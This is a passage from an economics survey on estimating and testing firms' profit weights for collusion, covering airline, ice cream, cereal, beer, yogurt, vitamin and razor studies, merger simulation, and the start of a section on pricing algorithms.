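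The estimates show that airlines with less contact cooperate less when they set fares. Because the estimates compare carriers with different amounts of contact, they depend less on temporary changes in demand than the cereal estimates do. They also fit the theory better than a single industry-wide weight would, since the theory predicts that the weight varies with the strength of the threat of retaliation. But something other than contact could explain the pattern, because airlines that share many routes also tend to be large and to have similar networks, and either of these might make their fares easier to coordinate.

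### Ice cream

Firms that sell differentiated products can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's part of the market. In *The Ice Cream Split*, Sullivan (2017) looked for this behaviour in the 2013 American market for super-premium ice cream, which Ben & Jerry's and Häagen-Dazs dominated. Häagen-Dazs was known for smooth, traditional flavours, and Ben & Jerry's for ice cream with chunks of chocolate, biscuit or nuts.

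Chocolate, coffee, strawberry and butter pecan made up 28.2% of Häagen-Dazs's sales. Ben & Jerry's could make all of them, but it sold them only in its own ice cream shops or as the base for a chunky flavour. Häagen-Dazs had earlier introduced a chunky range, in 1992, and Ben & Jerry's had later retaliated with smooth flavours and television advertising. Sullivan compares this episode to a price war.

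In the model, firms first choose their flavours, then see each other's choices and set prices. Each firm has a separate profit weight for each stage. When firm 1 chooses flavours, it maximises π₁ + κᶠπ₂, anticipating how both firms' prices will change as a result. When it sets prices, it maximises π₁ + κᵖπ₂, as in the ordinary profit-weight model. A firm could therefore compete hard on price while avoiding its rival's flavours, or do the reverse.

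Suppose a plain chocolate ice cream would earn Ben & Jerry's an extra 30 after launch costs and reduce Häagen-Dazs's profit by 50. Ben & Jerry's would launch it if its flavour weight were zero, but not if the weight were above 0.6, because it would then count Häagen-Dazs's loss as more than 30. If the researcher can estimate both amounts, the missing flavour is evidence of a high weight.

Sullivan allows for the possibilities that consumers simply prefer Ben & Jerry's chunky flavours and that plain ones cost it more to make. Sullivan gives each combination of brand and flavour its own quality level in the demand model, and estimates each product's marginal cost from the pricing decisions. To separate that cost from the price weight, Sullivan uses variables that shift and rotate demand, as Bresnahan proposed.

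Sullivan assumes that a company's flavours all cost the same to launch. If a smooth flavour cost Ben & Jerry's more to launch than another chunky one, perhaps because it needed new advertising, the extra cost would wrongly appear in the model's estimates as restraint towards its rival.

Sullivan found that the two companies colluded on prices and, to a substantial degree, on flavours. A study that looked only at prices would understate the harm to welfare. In one simulation, an antitrust authority stops the collusion on prices but not on flavours. The companies then offer far fewer flavours, and consumers can end up worse off than if the authority had done nothing. Sullivan calls this result speculative because it assumes the flavour weight would stay the same after the authority stepped in.

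Sullivan justifies having two weights by deriving them from a repeated game, following Black and colleagues. That game also assumes efficient collusion, so it does not explain two price weights that are both below one.

### Comparing the estimates

| Industry | Estimated weight | Main assumptions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, ABI and MillerCoors | 0.26 | Weight of zero before 2008; ABI's hidden costs changed in line with importers' | Markups 17–18% above Bertrand-Nash |
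| Beer, the two large brewers and Labatt's buyer | Slightly above 0.6 | Weights between 0 and 1; brewers outside the mergers and the sale compete | Coordination cancels 80–133% of the benefit of selling Labatt |
| Cereal, before October 1993 | 0.64 | Promotions settled in advance; one weight for every rival | Margins about twice the Bertrand-Nash level |
| Cereal, October 1993 to January 1996 | 0.18 | As above | Margins close to the Bertrand-Nash level |
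| Cereal, from February 1996 | −1.42 | As above | Median margin below 5% |
| Airlines | Rises with the number of shared routes | Gates unrelated to current shocks; the same relation in every period | Carriers with more contact cooperate more on fares |
| Ice cream | Separate positive weights for prices and flavours | Equal launch costs for all of a company's flavours | Looking only at prices understates the harm |

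Similar profit weights had different effects in cereal and beer. In the 2018 cereal draft, a weight of 0.28 raised margins by 25.6%, while the 2010 beer weight of 0.26 raised markups by 17% to 18%. The 1992 cereal weight of 0.64 therefore doesn't show that cereal makers were more than twice as collusive as brewers in 2010.

One reason is that the cereal weight applies to every rival and the beer weight to only one. Suppose a firm and the rivals whose profits it weighs all earn the same markup, and the part of the markup that comes from the firm's own demand stays fixed. A weight of 0.26 then raises the markup by about 12% if 40% of the firm's lost customers go to those rivals, and by about 26% if 80% do. The number of rivals included can therefore matter as much as the weight.

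The studies also use different baselines. The cereal researchers estimated a level of conduct in each period, while Miller and Weinberg set the level before 2008 to zero and measured later conduct relative to it. If the brewers were already coordinating before the venture, the estimated beer weight is too low, and the size of the error cannot be determined from the prices or the importers.

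## Testing a short list of models instead of estimating a weight

To estimate a profit weight, a researcher searches all its possible values for the one that best explains prices. The researcher can instead compare a few complete models of conduct, such as Bertrand-Nash pricing, full collusion and a weight fixed at 0.5, to see which fits best. Both approaches rely on Berry and Haile's principle that the costs implied by the right model vary only with things that affect cost.

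### The Rivers-Vuong test

Economists often make this comparison with a test that Douglas Rivers and Quang Vuong published in 2002. *Testing firm conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2024) explains how the test works for models of pricing.

Suppose the two firms in the running example use a weight of 0.6. The demand level is 80 in half the markets and 120 in the other half. Each firm charges 66.67 and sells 46.67 units where demand is low, and charges 100 and sells 70 units where it is high. The researcher knows the demand equations and that marginal cost does not depend on output, but does not know that marginal cost is zero.

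The researcher first calculates the markup that each model implies, q/(1 − 0.5κ), and subtracts it from the price to get a cost.

| Model | Implied cost, low demand | Implied cost, high demand | Difference | Lack of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| κ = 0.5 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 1.2 |
| κ = 1 | −26.67 | −40 | −13.33 | 44.4 |

In real data, the researcher would next remove the part of these costs that known factors, such as ingredient prices, can explain. What remains should be unrelated to any valid instrument. In this example, the instrument is the demand level. The lack of fit, Q, measures how far each model is from meeting this condition. With one instrument, Q is the squared covariance between the implied cost and the instrument, divided by the variance of the instrument. Here, Q equals the square of half the difference in implied costs.

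Q also measures how wrong a model's markups are. Duarte and colleagues prove that Q always equals the average squared error in the part of the markup that the instruments predict, so the researcher can rank the models without observing true markups. In these markets, true markups lie 16.67 above or below their average, depending on demand. The Bertrand-Nash model predicts deviations of only 11.67, so it is wrong by 5 in each market and its Q is 25.

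To allow for chance, the researcher compares two models with the statistic

T = √n × (Q₁ − Q₂)/σ,

where n is the number of observations and σ measures the sampling error in the difference. If the two models fit equally well, T follows a standard normal distribution. A value below −1.96 favours the first model and a value above 1.96 favours the second. With a longer list, the researcher compares every pair and keeps dropping the worst model until the test can't reject any that remain.

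T does not depend on the level of the implied costs, so the test does not penalise full collusion for implying negative costs. The researcher can check for negative costs separately. In their study of American yogurt, Duarte and colleagues ruled out collusion among manufacturers mainly because it implied a negative marginal cost for 32% of observations.

### Choosing between two wrong models

Suppose the list contains only κ = 0 and κ = 1, so both models are wrong. Hidden shocks move marginal cost with a standard deviation of 10. (Average cost must then be well above zero to keep costs positive, but raising it does not change the differences in the table.)

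A researcher could test each model separately by checking whether its implied costs are related to the demand level, which is called an Anderson-Rubin test. With 100 markets, the t-statistic is about 5.7 in absolute value for both models, so the researcher rejects both and learns little about conduct. The Rivers-Vuong statistic is −0.8, too small to choose between them. With 1,000 markets, the Rivers-Vuong statistic is −2.5, which favours Bertrand-Nash pricing, while a researcher using the separate tests would reject both models even more firmly.

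Duarte and colleagues compare the separate tests to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the Rivers-Vuong test to a preponderance of the evidence. The lower standard is useful because estimated demand is never exactly right, and in a large enough sample any error leads the separate tests to reject even the correct model of conduct.

Their yogurt data, with 205,123 observations from 1,309 stores in 2010, are large enough for this to happen. They considered five models of how manufacturers and supermarkets set prices, ruled out collusion among manufacturers, and tested the other four. The separate test statistics ranged from 315 to 575, against a critical value of 5.99, so the separate tests rejected all four. The Rivers-Vuong test still favoured the model in which manufacturers set the retail price, even though that model had the highest of the four separate statistics. This can happen because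 the separate test divides each model's error by the noise in its own implied costs.

The better of two models may still describe the firms' pricing poorly. In the running example, Bertrand-Nash pricing beats full collusion whenever the true weight is below two thirds. Yet at a weight of 0.6, prices have risen halfway from the Bertrand-Nash level to the monopoly level, and the firms earn three quarters of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. If full collusion is the only alternative tested, a result favoring Bertrand-Nash pricing is therefore weak evidence of competition. Adding a model with κ = 0.5 to the list would correct the mistake in this example.

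Different instruments can also favour different wrong models. Duarte and colleagues describe a case where two firms choose quantities, as in Cournot's model, but the researcher considers only perfect competition and Bertrand-Nash pricing. With logit demand, changes in a rival's cost favour perfect competition, but changes in a firm's own product can favour Bertrand-Nash pricing. They recommend running the test separately for each source of variation, because pooling the sources could hide the conflict.

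### Weak instruments

T is normally distributed only if the instruments can show that at least one of the models is wrong. If they can't, both models appear to fit perfectly, and T is one number near zero divided by another. This can happen because the models imply nearly the same markups or because the instruments barely affect markups. For example, a retail chain may charge the same price in hundreds of towns. A change in a rival's costs in one town then has almost no effect on the chain's price, so local costs are a poor instrument under any model.

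Duarte and colleagues provide a diagnostic F-statistic that combines the two separate tests. A low value means that it is hard to reject either model with these instruments. With two to nine instruments, the test wrongly rejects equal fit at most 7.5% of the time, compared with the intended 5%, so the main danger is missing a real difference. In one of their cases with two instruments, F must exceed 10.7 for the researcher to be confident that the test's best-case chance of detecting a difference is at least 95%. The threshold for a best-case chance of 50% is 6.6.

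In the yogurt tests, two sets of instruments each ruled out three of the four models, leaving only the one in which manufacturers set retail prices. One set was based on the number of products in a store and the other on local incomes and ages. Rivals' transport costs ruled out one model, and a measure of how many similar products were on sale ruled out none. The diagnostic F-statistics for that last set were all between 1.8 and 6.2, so the instruments were too weak to reject any model, and the result does not count against the others. An earlier study of yogurt by Sofia Villas-Boas favoured a different model, in which supermarkets set the retail price and manufacturers earn their profit from fixed fees.

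### Why pass-through matters

A researcher can sometimes tell in advance whether an instrument will separate two models. *Learning Firm Conduct* (Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this depends on cost pass-through, the amount by which prices change when a cost rises by one unit. With several products, pass-through is a table of the effects of each product's cost on every price. The next table shows part of it for the running example.

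| Weight κ | Rise in firm 1's price if its own cost rises by 10 | Rise in firm 1's price if firm 2's cost rises by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 5.27 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0 |

The models differ more in how firm 1 responds to firm 2's cost. A positive weight dampens that response, because firm 2 earns less on each customer who switches to it when its cost rises, and at κ = 1 the response disappears.

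Data on a rival's cost can't distinguish between some other models. Suppose shops charge twice their own cost in one model and three times their own cost in another. A rival's cost doesn't affect the price in either model. A tax of 1 per unit would distinguish them, because it raises the price by 2 in the first model and by 3 in the second.

Dearing and colleagues advise choosing the instrument according to what the researcher wants to predict, because taxes, rivals' costs and product characteristics test different features of a model. They wanted to find the marijuana tax that would raise the most revenue in Washington State, so they used changes in the tax rate as instruments. Using data from 2014 to 2017, they compared Bertrand-Nash pricing with "Keystone" pricing, an old retail rule of charging twice the cost. Keystone pricing fitted better and implied that revenue would peak at a tax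 of 38%, close to the 37% the state adopted in 2015.

### Two tests in the cereal industry

An earlier way to choose between models was to compare the margins they implied with those in company accounts. *Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Nevo, 2001) estimates demand for 25 American cereal brands, using data from up to 65 cities over 20 quarters. It then calculates the margins that would result if each brand were priced separately, if each company set the prices of all its brands together, and if all the companies colluded.

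Accounting estimates put the actual margin at about 46% of the retail price. Nevo treated this as a rough figure and used store-brand prices to set a lower bound of 31% and census data to set an upper bound of 64%. Bertrand-Nash pricing by companies with several brands was consistent with these figures, while full collusion implied margins that were too high. Nevo concluded that cereal was profitable because companies owned many distinct brands and used advertising to shape how buyers saw them.

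The conclusion depends heavily on the demand model. Under the plain logit, Nevo could not reject full collusion across all brands, which implied a margin of 54%. Nevo preferred a richer model because the logit imposes unrealistic patterns of switching between brands. Differences in estimated demand probably also explain much of the conflict between Nevo's conclusion and the weight of 0.64 that Michel and colleagues estimated for the early 1990s. Both studies found high margins, but Bertrand-Nash pricing could account for only about half of the margins in Michel and colleagues' estimates.

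Nevo also notes that he did not test a "continuum of models" between the chosen ones. He could have missed collusion between two companies, or on a few similar brands.

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry*, tested a matrix of intermediate weights. They calculated these from share ownership using O'Brien and Salop's formula, assuming that shareholders influence managers in proportion to their holdings. This assumption gives an average weight of about 0.7 among large listed American companies. The weights differ usefully between cereal makers. A charitable foundation with no stake in the rivals held 20% to 30% of Kellogg's, which reduces the weight that Kellogg's should put on the rivals' profits, and the Post brand changed owners several times.

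With data from 2007 to 2017, they compared these weights with ordinary Bertrand-Nash pricing. They used product characteristics and other outside variables to predict how much the two models' markups should differ for each product, and made that prediction their only instrument. This concentrates the test on the products and periods where the models disagree most. Bertrand-Nash pricing fitted better whichever outside variables they used. When they instead assumed linear relationships, as most earlier studies had, the results were inconsistent across different sets of variables.

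Managers might follow only part of their shareholders' common interest, so Backus and colleagues also tried multiplying all the weights by a fraction. They could reject fractions of 30% or more. Below that, the markups were too similar to tell apart. If ownership implied a weight of 0.7, this would rule out actual weights above about 0.2. Even a weight of 0.2 raises the price in the running example by 7%. The test also provides little evidence about tacit collusion, because colluding firms need not follow the pattern of weights that shared ownership implies.

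### A test without demand or costs

All these tests require an estimate of demand. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* shows that fully colluding firms treat their partners' products like their own, and uses this result to build a test that doesn't require one. The researcher first regresses each product's price on its own characteristics and the total characteristics of the firm's other products. A second regression includes the suspected partners' products in that total. If the second regression explains prices significantly better by the Rivers-Vuong test, the evidence favours collusion.

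The method needs only prices, product characteristics and a record of which firm owns each product. It assumes that marginal cost is constant and that firms set prices. It can't work if every firm has a single product.

The paper tested the method on simulated industries with six firms, 36 products and 100 markets, and compared it with the usual test based on markups. The next table gives the median statistic from 500 simulated data sets when the researcher suspects all six firms of colluding. Values above 1.65 indicate collusion and values below −1.65 indicate competition, so a median beyond either threshold means the test gives that result in at least half of the data sets.

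| True weight | Price regressions, logit demand | Markup test, logit demand | Price regressions, varied tastes | Markup test, varied tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.66 | −7.13 | −2.74 | −8.60 |
| 0.3 | −0.60 | −4.08 | −2.46 | −6.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | −1.76 | −2.11 | −5.14 |
| 0.7 | 1.85 | 0.48 | −0.73 | −2.48 |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 2.60 | 2.29 | −0.83 |
| 1 | 3.31 | 3.56 | 3.62 | −0.46 |

With logit demand, the price regressions usually detect collusion once the weight reaches 0.7. When buyers' tastes vary, they usually do so only at a weight of about 0.9, and at 0.5 they usually indicate competition. Smaller coalitions are harder to detect. When only two of the six firms collude, the median at a weight of 1 is just 0.89 with logit demand and 1.29 with varied tastes.

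The markup test does badly at high weights when tastes vary, but the researcher in these simulations was not given a variable that affects cost and could have made the demand estimates more accurate. The test would probably do better with good cost data.

The price regressions can also mislead when a firm's closest substitutes belong to its suspected partners. Those products then strongly affect its price even under competition, so the collusion regression may fit better. According to the paper, a warning sign of this error is that the added characteristics have opposite effects on price in the two regressions.

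For South Korean cars, where the true form of pricing was fairly clear, the method gave a sensible result. Hyundai and Kia belong to the same parent company, and the test favoured joint pricing within parent companies over separate pricing by each brand and over three wider forms of collusion. For South Korean instant noodles in the 2010s, it favoured competition over every form of collusion considered. The country's competition authority had fined the four main producers for price-fixing in 2012, but the Supreme Court overturned the decision in 2015. The noodle result is less conclusive because, in the simulations, the test also often favoured competition when firms put substantial weight on each other's profits.

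### Testing or estimating

When markups depend on a single κ, a researcher can either test chosen values of κ or estimate it. The two approaches, which Lorenzo Magnolfi and Christopher Sullivan compared in a 2022 paper, are closely related. If the researcher in the first example kept adding weights to the list, the lack of fit would fall to zero at 0.6, which is also the estimate.

Testing has a clear advantage when theory supplies a whole matrix of weights, which would be very hard to estimate freely. Backus and colleagues needed only one instrument because ownership data had already fixed the weights, and they only had to test whether those weights fitted better than zeros.

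But a test can only return a weight on the list. In the running example, a test between Bertrand-Nash pricing and full collusion would classify the beer industry's weight of 0.26 as competition, although Miller and Weinberg found that coordination raised markups by 17% to 18%. An estimate with a confidence interval is more informative about partial collusion.

Estimation has the opposite problem, because it produces a number even when no constant weight describes the firms. Suppose the firms in the running example follow the Keystone rule. If cost is 40, they charge 80, which matches a weight of −1. They charge 100 if cost is 50, which matches a weight of zero, and 120 if cost is 60, which matches a weight of 0.67. They follow the same rule each time, and neither firm considers its rival's profit. A test could identify the rule, but only if the researcher had included it in the list of models.

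A statistically significant estimate is also weaker evidence of collusion than it seems. Duarte and colleagues show that testing whether an estimated conduct parameter differs from its value under a given model is equivalent to testing that model alone. With enough data, a small error in the demand estimates is enough to make this test reject a weight of zero even when firms compete fully. A researcher who estimates a positive κ can guard against this by also using a Rivers-Vuong test to check whether a model with that weight fits better than Bertrand-Nash pricing.

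Neither approach avoids Corts's objection. In the earlier example of collusion under fluctuating demand, Bertrand-Nash pricing fits perfectly, so it would also beat every other constant weight in a test. A researcher could add a repeated game to the list and calculate its markups from the incentive constraint, but the cereal and yogurt studies compared only static models.

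## Using an estimated weight to predict the effect of a merger

A competition authority reviewing a merger has to predict what prices will be after the merger. Its economists can estimate a profit weight from past prices, but they also need to know whether the merger will change that weight.

### Holding the weight fixed

*Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) describes the standard procedure. Economists estimate demand, assume a form of conduct (usually Bertrand-Nash pricing), and infer marginal costs from observed prices. They then update which firm owns each product and solve for the new prices. To use a profit weight, they put the estimated κ into the internalisation matrix and simulate the merger by changing only the entries between the merging firms from κ to 1.

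The simulation holds conduct fixed, so it captures only the merger's unilateral effects, which are the price changes that occur because the merging firms stop competing with each other. It leaves out coordinated effects, which occur when a merger makes collusion easier or harder.

Suppose a third firm joins the running example. Each firm has zero cost and sells 100 − its own price + 0.25 × the sum of its rivals' prices. For any common weight κ, the price is the same as with two firms, so all three charge 80 when κ is 0.5. Firms 1 and 2 then merge, with no cost savings.

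| | Merging firms' price | Third firm's price |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 80 | 80 |
| Prediction with κ fixed at 0.5 | 87.36 | 82.76 |
| Prediction if κ is wrongly assumed to be 0 | 90.43 | 82.61 |
| Outcome in a repeated game | 88.24 | 80.86 |

As in the earlier two-firm merger, an economist who assumes Bertrand-Nash pricing infers a marginal cost of 20 and overestimates how much the merging firms will raise their prices.

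### Why a merger can change the weight

In the last row of the table, each firm cares only about its own profit, and the threat of permanent reversion to Bertrand-Nash prices supports the price of 80. This requires a discount factor of about 0.22. If the firms keep that discount factor after the merger and again collude as fully as the threat allows, the new prices correspond to weights of 0.60 for the merged firm and 0.40 for the third firm.

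The third firm's weight falls because a price war would hurt it less after the merger. In a price war, the merged firm would charge 78.26, whereas its two parts would each have charged 66.67, so the third firm would earn 4,839 instead of 4,444. Its collusive price therefore has to stay closer to the price it would choose for itself, and rises by 0.86 rather than the 2.76 that the fixed weight predicts.

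The two approaches even lead to different conclusions about whether the merger is profitable. The merging firms together earned 9,600 before the merger. Afterward they would earn 9,639 if κ stayed at 0.5, but only 9,536 in the repeated game, where they would need cost savings to make the merger profitable.

Among more patient firms, a merger can undermine collusion. If δ is 0.6, the three firms can all charge the monopoly price of 100, and holding the weight fixed at 1 predicts that the merger won't change prices. But after the merger, the third firm would stick to 100 only if δ were at least 0.80. The firms could still sustain prices of about 100.65 and 97.21 and lose very little profit. If they can't agree on unequal prices and must either collude fully or compete, prices fall to 78.26 and 69.57.

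Conduct has changed in different directions after mergers. The estimated weight rose in beer and fell in cereal, and Aryal and colleagues found tougher competition after Southwest bought AirTran. *Multimarket Contact, Merger, and Airline Collusion* (2024) found too little evidence to conclude that airlines became more collusive after United merged with Continental. That test is fairly weak because its regressions could not control for lasting differences between pairs of airlines.

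### A model of price leadership

In *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers*, Miller, Sheu and Weinberg (2021) replace the weight with an explicit incentive constraint. They base the model on how American brewers set prices. According to the US Department of Justice, ABI usually announced its annual price increase in late summer, and MillerCoors largely followed.

In the model, ABI announces a price elevation m for each region, and all the brewers then set their prices at the same time. ABI and its followers charge

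pⱼ = pⱼᴺ + m

for each of their products, where pⱼᴺ is the Bertrand-Nash price. Modelo and Heineken stay outside the coalition and maximise their own current profits. The announcement binds no one, but it tells the followers which of the many sustainable prices to expect.

ABI chooses the elevations that maximise its own profit, subject to an incentive constraint for every member of the coalition, including itself:

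πᵢ(m) + [η/(1 − η)]πᵢ(m) ≥ πᵢᵈ(m) + [η/(1 − η)]πᵢᴺ.

Here πᵢ(m) is firm i's profit from following, πᵢᵈ(m) is its profit from undercutting, and πᵢᴺ is its profit in a price war at Bertrand-Nash prices. Each is a total over 37 regions. The timing parameter η replaces the discount factor. It combines the firms' patience, the time a firm can undercut before its rivals react, and the length of the price war, because market data can't separate these three.

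For any assumed m, the economist can work out costs in four steps:

1. Calculate the outsiders' costs from their observed prices, since they simply maximise current profit.
2. Subtract m from the coalition's prices to get its Bertrand-Nash prices.
3. Solve for the prices that the outsiders would charge in response.
4. Use all these Bertrand-Nash prices to calculate the coalition's costs.

The economist then searches for the elevations that ABI would have chosen, given η. At those elevations, the most tempted firm's constraint holds with equality.

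A single observed price is still consistent with many values of η. In the two-firm running example, a price of 80 fits an elevation of 5, a marginal cost of 12.50 and an η of 0.09, but it fits an elevation of 13.33, a marginal cost of zero and an η of 0.22 equally well. Miller and colleagues resolve this by assuming, as Miller and Weinberg did when they estimated κ, that ABI's costs did not change relative to the importers' after the 2008 venture.

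An η of 0.26 fits this assumption best, and Bertrand-Nash pricing again fits badly. With η at 0.26, the average elevation was $1.20 per 12-pack in fiscal year 2007 and $1.80 in 2010. Values of η from about 0.20 to 0.30 are also consistent with the data, and they imply a 2010 elevation between $1.27 and $2.22.

Price leadership raised the industry's profit 17% above the Bertrand-Nash level in 2006 and 2007, and 22% above it in 2010 and 2011. Consumers lost about 1.6 times as much as the brewers gained in the earlier years and 1.8 times as much in the later ones. The brewers were already coordinating in 2006, but Miller and Weinberg assume a starting weight of zero, so their later estimate of 0.26 is probably too low.

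The low η could result, roughly, from values such as an annual discount factor of 0.9, a 10% chance each year that the game ends, two years of unpunished undercutting and a one-year price war. Two years seems a long time for brewers not to react to a rival's lower prices. If they reacted after one year, η would be 0.45. Miller and colleagues suggest that fear of antitrust penalties or of an accidental price war may also hold prices down. Such fear would not alter their estimates of past costs and markups, but it could change the merger predictions if it grows with the price elevation.

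### Two simulated beer mergers

Miller and colleagues compared 2010 prices with and without the MillerCoors merger. They also simulated ABI's purchase of Modelo as the companies first proposed it. The Justice Department approved that deal in 2013 only after Modelo's American brands went to another company. The table gives the changes in dollars per 12-pack.

| | MillerCoors, estimated cost savings | MillerCoors, no savings | ABI–Modelo, no savings | ABI–Modelo, large savings |
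|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price elevation, domestic brewers | +0.51 | +0.39 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| ABI's Bertrand-Nash price | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.20 | 0 |
| ABI's actual price | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.59 | +0.32 |
| Coors's or Modelo's actual price | +0.52 | +1.28 | +3.39 | +1.53 |

Before the merger, Coors was the firm most tempted to undercut. If it had stayed independent in 2010, it would have earned $11.85 million by following ABI, $12.77 million by undercutting, and $9.22 million in a price war. Undercutting would therefore have gained it $0.92 million once and cost it $2.63 million in each later period. With an η of 0.26, the losses in all later periods together count as 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, times one period's loss. That is about $0.92 million, the same as the gain.

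At the same elevation and costs, the merged company would have gained $1.37 million by undercutting but lost the equivalent of $1.84 million, so ABI could raise the elevation without provoking a price war. The cost savings reduced the total price rise but strengthened coordination. They made MillerCoors's sales more profitable and a price war more expensive, which increased the elevation further.

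In the ABI–Modelo merger, ABI gains control of an outsider that had been holding down domestic prices. The "large savings" in the last column are just large enough that a standard Bertrand-Nash simulation would predict no change in any price. With the same savings, ABI's price rises by 32 cents and Modelo's by $1.53 in the price-leadership model.

Economists who kept κ at zero, Miller and Weinberg's starting value, would also have missed most of the effect of the MillerCoors merger, because they would have predicted almost no change in ABI's price.

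Miller and colleagues report that the MillerCoors merger costs consumers about 1% of the industry's pre-merger profit if the elevation stays fixed and about 12% if it adjusts. They do not simulate a fixed positive weight κ, which is a different restriction because it would let the elevation vary with ownership and costs.

The price-leadership model of Miller and colleagues has a fixed parameter too. They keep η the same after a merger, although firms might detect undercutting sooner when there are fewer of them. They also keep the coalition's membership fixed and ignore new entry. The model works only if the firms were coordinating before the merger, so it can't predict whether a merger would turn competition into collusion.

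### Vitamins and razors

Economists can check a repeated-game model more closely when they know how the firms colluded. *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) studies the explicit vitamin cartels that the Swiss company Roche organised in the 1990s. Court and European Commission records document the cartels' quotas, their members' costs, and the threats they made. The firms met every three months and checked one another's reported sales against trade statistics.

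The model assumes that the firms either keep to quotas that maximise their joint profit or return permanently to competition. With an annual discount factor near 0.8, the incentive to collude on vitamin C probably turned negative around 1995, when that cartel collapsed after Chinese producers had expanded. For vitamins A and E and beta carotene, the incentive stayed positive until the authorities intervened in 1999. The match with both outcomes is good evidence for the model, although the vitamin C result depends on the chosen discount factor.

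Igami and Sugaya then simulated BASF's 2001 purchase of Takeda's vitamin business as if it had happened in 1991. The merger would have strengthened the vitamin C cartel if it reduced costs little or not at all, but cost savings of more than 25% would have weakened the cartel by widening the cost gap between the merged firm and its high-cost rivals. In other mergers, removing the highest-cost producer left the remaining firms more alike and made collusion easier, while removing a medium-cost producer could destabilise the cartel.

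*Quantifying the Coordinated Effects of Partial Horizontal Acquisitions* (Brito, Ribeiro and Vasconcelos, 2013) applies a similar method to partial ownership. In 1989 Gillette agreed to buy Wilkinson Sword's American razor business. It dropped the plan after the Justice Department sued, but kept a 22.9% non-voting stake in Wilkinson's parent company. The paper estimates demand for disposable razors and calculates the lowest discount factor at which every firm would stick to full collusion.

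Before any acquisition, that threshold was 0.888, set by the small producer American Safety Razor. It rose slightly after each of the four simulated acquisitions, including a full takeover by Gillette, so collusion became slightly harder. The paper nevertheless concludes that the acquisitions make coordination more likely, which contradicts its calculations. A small change in the threshold matters only if the firms' actual discount factor is close to it. The method also considers only full collusion, so it can't detect the partial adjustments that produce the beer results.

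### What practitioners make of these methods

The UK's Office of Fair Trading commissioned RBB Economics' *Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011) to examine whether merger reviews should use conjectural variations. The report argues that economists can't predict how a merger would change firms' conjectures, because the theory doesn't explain them. Profit weights raise much the same difficulty. In one of the report's examples, one firm set its price before its rival, and a conjectural-variation model calibrated to the pre-merger market overstated the price rise by 50%.

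Sonia Jaffe and Glen Weyl defended holding conjectures fixed as a way to define unilateral effects, and counted any change in conjectures as a coordinated effect. RBB Economics replies that if conjectures matter before a merger, an authority should ask how the merger might change them. It also doubts that economists could estimate conjectures reliably in time for a merger review. It advises studying how firms actually respond to one another, even if a full model is not feasible.

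Farrell is more willing to use a simple parameter, but wants it to describe how firms ordinarily respond to a rival's price, rather than threats. Suppose a firm cuts its price, and each rival cuts its own price enough to win back a fraction R of the sales it would otherwise lose. If three equal firms compete only for one another's customers, these responses cancel R/2 of the first firm's sales gain. With 100 firms, they cancel only R/99. A merger from three firms to two would double the effect from R/2 to R, even if R stayed the same. Farrell suggests assuming that R is fairly stable and lies between zero and one, but acknowledges that no standard model shows how it varies with market conditions.

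Daubenspeck, Maxwell Koegel and colleagues (2023), in *Recent Advances in Economic Methodology for Coordinated Effects*, argue that authorities can now simulate coordinated effects about as rigorously as unilateral ones, using mostly the same data. They limit this claim to markets where firms already collude, openly or tacitly, and where documents or pricing patterns show how they do it. The economist should also have evidence about which firm limits the collusive price. If the merger involves neither that firm nor one that has resisted coordination, it may not raise prices any further. (One of them, Nathan Miller, co-wrote the beer studies.)

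American courts have also wanted to know how a merger would affect coordination. Daubenspeck and colleagues contrast two cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission stopped Tronox's purchase of Cristal in 2018 partly by showing that the deal would make the market more transparent. In 2020 a court refused to block Evonik's purchase of PeroxyChem because the Commission had pointed to higher concentration but had not otherwise shown that coordination would become easier. Holding an estimated κ fixed would not have supplied the missing evidence, since it assumes that coordination stays the same.

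### When a fixed weight is good enough

Holding the weight fixed is safest when it comes from something the merger doesn't change, such as a shareholding or a manager's contract. It also works if the firms are patient enough to charge the monopoly price both before and after the merger, which in the three-firm example requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.80.

For partial collusion, the approximation is better when the merging firms are a small part of the market. Suppose the running example has ten equal firms instead of three, with half of each firm's lost customers still going to rivals and a starting price of 80. If two firms merge, the predicted prices with a fixed weight of 0.5 are 81.23 for the merged firm and 80.14 for the others. In the repeated game, the prices are 81.57 and 80.04.

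The fixed weight is least reliable when the merger involves the firm most tempted to undercut, brings an outsider into the coalition, or makes the colluding firms' costs and sizes much more or less alike. The two beer mergers did at least one of these things, so a simulation with a single κ would have made the predictions look more precise than they were. If the economist can't model the incentive constraint, a range of post-merger weights reflects the uncertainty better. In the three-firm example, weights from 0.4 to 0.6 give prices of 85.30 to 89.55 for the merging firms and 79.86 to 85.82 for the third firm, and both ranges contain the repeated-game outcome.

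## What profit weights can say about pricing algorithms

A researcher who simulates a market chooses the firms' costs and the demand equations, so they can calculate the profit weight that matches the simulated prices without the instruments and cost assumptions that the beer and cereal studies needed. Explaining why the algorithms charge those prices is harder.

### From the profit-gain index to a weight

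Emilio Calvano and three co-authors set the pattern for these simulations in 2020. Two algorithms repeatedly set prices for differentiated products, and each sees only past prices and its own profit. Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table of how much long-run profit it expects from each price, given the prices both firms charged last period. It usually picks the price with the highest entry, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table as profits come in. To measure the outcome they used the profit-gain index,

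Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is average profit per firm, πᴺ is the Bertrand-Nash profit and πᴹ is the joint monopoly profit.

In the running example, a Δ of 0.8 means a profit of 4,889 per firm. Each firm earns that much when both charge 85.09, which corresponds to a κ of 0.65. The next table repeats the calculation for other values, and for the logit demand that Calvano and colleagues used.

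| Profit-gain index Δ | Price in the running example | κ in the running example | κ with Calvano and colleagues' demand |
|---|---|---|---|
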